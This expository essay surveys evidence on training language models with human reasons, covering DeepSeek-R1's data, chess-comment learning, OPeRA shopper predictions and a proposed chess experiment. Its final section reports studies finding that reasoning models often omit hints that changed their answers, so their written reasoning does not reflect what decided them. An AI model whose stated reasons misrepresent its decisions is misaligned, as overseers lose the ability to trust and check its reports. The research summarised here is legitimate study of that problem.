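DeepSeek-R1's underlying model had also learned from human reasoning earlier, through found data. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that this model had trained on web pages and e-books with a large amount of mathematics and code. Training on so much reasoning enabled it to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, so not all of the reasoning was human.

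R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then had human annotators rewrite some of it in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, had a model restyle human reasoning.

DeepSeek made its model's reasoning sound like a person thinking aloud mainly because users prefer that style, and it warns in its supplement that the style may make them trust the model more than they should. The style also creates a problem for anyone collecting human reasoning from the web, because first-person text that sounds like someone thinking aloud may be a model's reasoning in a style that annotators chose.

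The first version trained on the restyled text scored 59.0% on the same exam. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between this score and R1-Zero's 77.9% to having only thousands of examples. This version also hadn't been through reinforcement learning yet, so its score doesn't show whether human style helps or hurts. The finished model scored 79.8%.

Only the first of DeepSeek's three objections would trouble a developer who wants to predict people. That developer's model has to learn human biases, and if it reasons better than people do, it may fail to predict their mistakes.

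### What forum comments taught a chess program

There is less evidence on found rationales, and some of it is old. *SentiMATE* (Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy, 2019) tried to teach a program chess from online comments by reducing each comment to a judgment of the move as good or bad.

Kamlish and colleagues began with about 300,000 comments from the chess site GameKnot. Jhamtani and colleagues' classifier found only about 1,000 that judged a move's quality, so Kamlish and colleagues labelled 2,700 comments by hand and trained a better classifier. They also added comments from six other websites. This left them with 15,000 usable moves, a yield of at most 5%.

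A second classifier then labelled each comment as favourable or not. A classifier trained on film reviews would be little use for this, because "An attack on the queen" sounds negative but is usually good for the player making the attack. The second classifier correctly labelled 91% of the comments held back for testing. A neural network then learned to predict these labels from the board before and after each move, and the program used the predictions to choose its own moves.

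The program won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It also won both games against a version of the earlier program DeepChess that looked only one move ahead. The program had trouble delivering checkmate, so the researchers stopped each game after 40 moves and used the chess engine Stockfish to determine who was ahead.

The result suggests that the comments contained some information about which moves are good, although the program played poorly. It failed to beat a random opponent in 19 games out of 100, and other programs were already far stronger in 2019. The result doesn't show whether the reasons in the comments were useful, because the network never received those reasons. The exclamation and question marks that annotators put after good and bad moves might have worked just as well.

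Harini and colleagues' recent experiments with Agadmator-2K did use the narrator's full explanations, but the model trained on them without an engine did badly. Neither project shows that training on people's reasons for their moves helps a model choose better ones.

### Do shoppers' reasons help to predict what they do next?

The most relevant evidence for predicting people comes from *OPeRA*, a dataset that includes commissioned reasons. Its 51 shoppers installed a browser extension and used Amazon as they normally would for four weeks. After certain kinds of action, the extension had an 8% chance of opening a window that asked why they had done it. This is a Level 3 request in Ericsson and Simon's terms, so some answers may be guesses. But the question came almost immediately after the action, and the shoppers were buying things they actually wanted.

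The researchers gave four language models, none trained on the dataset, the record of a shopping session up to a certain point and asked them to predict the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact button the shopper clicked or the exact words they typed. In some tests, the record also included any reasons the shopper had given for earlier actions.

The test without reasons also left out the shopper's personal profile. The fair comparison is therefore with a test that left out the profile but kept the reasons:

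| Model | Next action, with reasons | Next action, without | Session outcome (F1), with reasons | Session outcome (F1), without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 21.3% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 8.8% | 0.33 | 0.34 |

*OPeRA* concludes that removing the reasons generally made predictions worse. For predicting the next action, though, the differences are all under one percentage point, and two of the four models did slightly better without the reasons. Without them, GPT-4.1 got noticeably worse at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase and what type of action would come next. The other three models hardly changed on either measure. The test used only 90 sessions, so even GPT-4.1's result could be partly chance.

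There was little chance of finding a large benefit. At least 320 of the 527 sessions in the filtered dataset contain no reasons, and any reason given explains something the shopper has already done. Such a reason helps only if it reveals a goal that will affect later choices. For example, "I need a present for my nephew" could be useful for the rest of the session, but "I clicked by mistake" would not be.

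The models also rarely predicted that shoppers would leave the site without buying, a bias that a few reasons were unlikely to correct. Shoppers left in 40 of the 902 actions that the models had to predict, but DeepSeek-R1 predicted this only five times, and Claude and Llama never did. The researchers suspect that developers have trained these models to finish tasks, so the models predict that shoppers will finish theirs.

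Training on the decisions themselves made a much bigger difference. On *OPeRA*'s data, Lu and colleagues' small Qwen model predicted 4.1% of actions before training and 32.0% after training on actions alone. Adding the model-written reasons raised this by only about three points. In Lu and colleagues' larger dataset, the trained model had learned that people often search again when a search goes wrong. When one shopper typed "tee conector", it correctly predicted that they would search for "tee connector" next, while Claude predicted that they would click on a product.

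A developer can therefore learn a lot about people from found decisions without reasons. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether shoppers' own reasons would have helped more than a model's, and the filtered dataset probably has too few shoppers' reasons (207) to find out.

### Comparing found and commissioned reasons directly

None of these experiments trains one model on found reasons and another on commissioned reasons for the same decisions. Du et al. and Chandra et al. compare people's writing with a model's. Kamlish et al. use only found comments, and *OPeRA* compares having a few reasons with having none.

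The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Chandra and colleagues, who happened to use one dataset of each kind. The solutions in MATH are found data, because people in the world of mathematics competitions wrote them to help students. Contractors wrote the solutions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, specifically for training models. When trained on Gemma's correct answers instead of human ones, the smallest Gemma scored 6 points higher on MATH and 9 points higher on GSM8K, while Llama scored 3 points higher on MATH and 19 points higher on GSM8K. We can't conclude that commissioned solutions are worse than found ones, because the GSM8K problems are easier and the researchers trained on only 594 of them.

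Chess would be a good subject for a proper test:

1. Choose several thousand moves from well-known games that enthusiasts have already discussed online.
2. Pay players of about the same strength to explain the same moves, without showing them the discussion. Both groups are then onlookers, and the main difference is that only one is writing on request.
3. Have a language model explain the moves too.
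4. Cut the three sets to the same size, and train a copy of one model on each. Train a fourth copy on the moves alone.
5. Test every copy on new games, once for the strength of its moves and once for how well it predicts what people play and what they say about it.

The last step matters because nearly all the evidence so far is about whether models get right answers, and a mathematics score can't show whether a model has learned how people think. Without the fourth copy, a developer could mistake the benefit of seeing more chess moves for the benefit of reading about them. Li and colleagues may have made a similar mistake with Chinese writing in COIG-Writer.

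Differences in length and style can distort the comparison. If the paid players write three times as much as the enthusiasts, a better score for a model trained on their writing might only reflect the extra text. Paraphrasing both sets with a model would remove most differences in style, and comparing the results before and after would show how much style had mattered.

### Do models act on the reasons they write?

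Training a model to write a reason before its decision doesn't guarantee that the reason affects the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested shoppers. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Later that year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found written reasoning more dependable on tasks that a model can't do without it. Flawed reasoning can also accompany a right answer. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with right answers and found flawed reasoning in four. A developer who has trained a model on chess rationales could test whether its written reasons affect its moves by editing them. Suppose the model gives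 "only four minutes left" as its reason for trading queens. If it still trades when the developer changes this to "an hour left", the clock probably had little effect on its choice.
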